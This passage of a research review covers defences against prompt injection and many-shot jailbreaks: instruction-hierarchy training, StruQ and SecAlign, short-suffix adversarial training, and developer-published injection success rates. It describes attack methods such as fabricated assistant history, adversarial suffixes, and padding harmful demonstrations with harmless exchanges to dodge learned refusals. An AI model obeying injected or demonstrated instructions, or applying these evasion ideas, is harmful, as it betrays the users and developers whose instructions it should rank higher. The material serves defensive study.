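Developers can also train a model to give some parts of a prompt more authority than others. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on an instruction hierarchy that OpenAI researchers had proposed the year before. The hierarchy ranks the system message first, followed by the user's message, the conversation history and tool outputs. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source.

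The 13 models, most of them from 2024, often failed to do so. When the instructions conflicted, GPT-4o's average score fell from 91.9 to 70.0 and Llama-3.1-70B's from 92.3 to 14.0. GPT-4o did best, probably because OpenAI had trained it for this.

OpenAI later gave GPT-5 Mini further training on such conflicts. Its score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between the system message and the user, and from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between the developer and the user. It stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between the system message and the developer. The model did as well as before on difficult science questions, but its win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

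StruQ and SecAlign, two methods against prompt injection, use a simpler division between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Both train the model on examples with instructions injected into the untrusted data. StruQ trains the model to answer only the trusted instruction. SecAlign trains it on pairs of replies to prefer the reply that ignores the injected instruction over the one that obeys it.

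All of this training deals with conflicts between instructions, but a demonstration may contain no instruction. If a prompt contains only ten polite questions, each followed by an insulting reply, the model may have nothing to rank or reject. The training could still help if the model learned more generally that text from a low-ranked source shouldn't shape its behaviour. The tests in *IHEval* can't show whether models learn this, because their low-ranked text either contains a conflicting instruction or agrees with the higher-ranked instruction.

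Liu and colleagues' experiments on reckless advice don't settle this either. Grok seemed to give tool results less authority than the assistant's earlier turns, but only when the user told it to continue the harmful pattern.

An attacker who writes the whole transcript is harder to stop this way. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that assistant turns in training data usually follow the developer's rules, whereas user messages and tool results may contain anything. A model may therefore learn to trust text marked as its own. *IHEval* ranks conversation history below the current user message, which would help if the two conflicted, but in a many-shot attack the final user message asks for the same kind of behaviour that the false history demonstrates.

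### Short attacks, long attacks and mixed sets

Training on very long attacks takes a lot of compute. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, found that training on short ones can be enough when the attacks are adversarial suffixes, which are optimised strings of tokens that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. They trained five open models to refuse requests with suffixes of up to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of up to 120. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of the attacks by at least 30% in every experiment.

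Their theory concerns in-context examples. It describes a simplified one-layer network that learns a numerical rule from examples while an attacker alters the last few of them. If the network trains on prompts with M altered examples and then faces prompts with N, the part of the error limit that depends on these numbers grows in proportion to

N² / M⁴

If the attacker alters four times as many examples, N² becomes 16 times as large. Doubling M cancels this, because M⁴ also becomes 16 times as large. The length of the training attacks therefore needs to grow only as the square root of the length of the real attacks.

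Taken literally, the rule suggests that training on attacks with ten examples would protect against attacks with about a hundred. Anil and colleagues' results give little support for this, since harmful replies kept becoming more likely as they added examples beyond the ten used in training. The theory also covers a different kind of attacker, which makes small changes to the inputs to cause any error it can, whereas a many-shot attacker supplies examples that all demonstrate one behaviour. Fu and colleagues tested suffixes and two other kinds of jailbreak on real models, but not many-shot attacks.

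There is also little evidence on training with mixed or contradictory demonstrations. In Ackerman and Panickssery's training attacks, every example before the final reply showed the bad behaviour. Anil and colleagues added prompts full of harmless examples, but kept these separate from the harmful ones. A model trained only on uniform sets could learn the shortcut of refusing after a long run of harmful replies, which an attacker might get around by adding harmless exchanges. Dai and Patel made a similar guess about GPT-OSS-20B.

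A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of a model to resist harmful examples, one on sets containing only harmful examples and the other on sets that also contain harmless replies and refusals. Both kinds of set would contain the same number of harmful examples, and the researchers would then attack each copy with both kinds. If the first copy resisted only the uniform attacks, it would have learned to detect agreement among the examples.

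### What developers report for recent models

The robustness figures that developers publish mostly concern prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6, the series before GPT-6. OpenAI attacked the models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it trained through self-play. About 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks, which hide instructions in web pages, emails, files or tool results, succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time across the three models in the series.

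These are rates per attempt in OpenAI's own test environments. At 3.77%, an attacker who made twenty independent attempts would have about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. Results on harmful requests were mixed for the more capable Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In multi-turn conversations, it did about as well as Mythos 5. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card for the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has a section on prompt injection in agents.

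None of these figures gives a slope for many-shot attacks. Neither a low success rate against injected instructions nor a test with a few turns of conversation shows how a model would respond to 500 consistent demonstrations. Developers could measure the slope by running the same harmful requests after 0, 8, 64 and 512 examples, and publish the likelihood of a harmful reply at each length. They would also need to test useful examples at the same lengths, because a model that ignored all demonstrations would have a flat slope.
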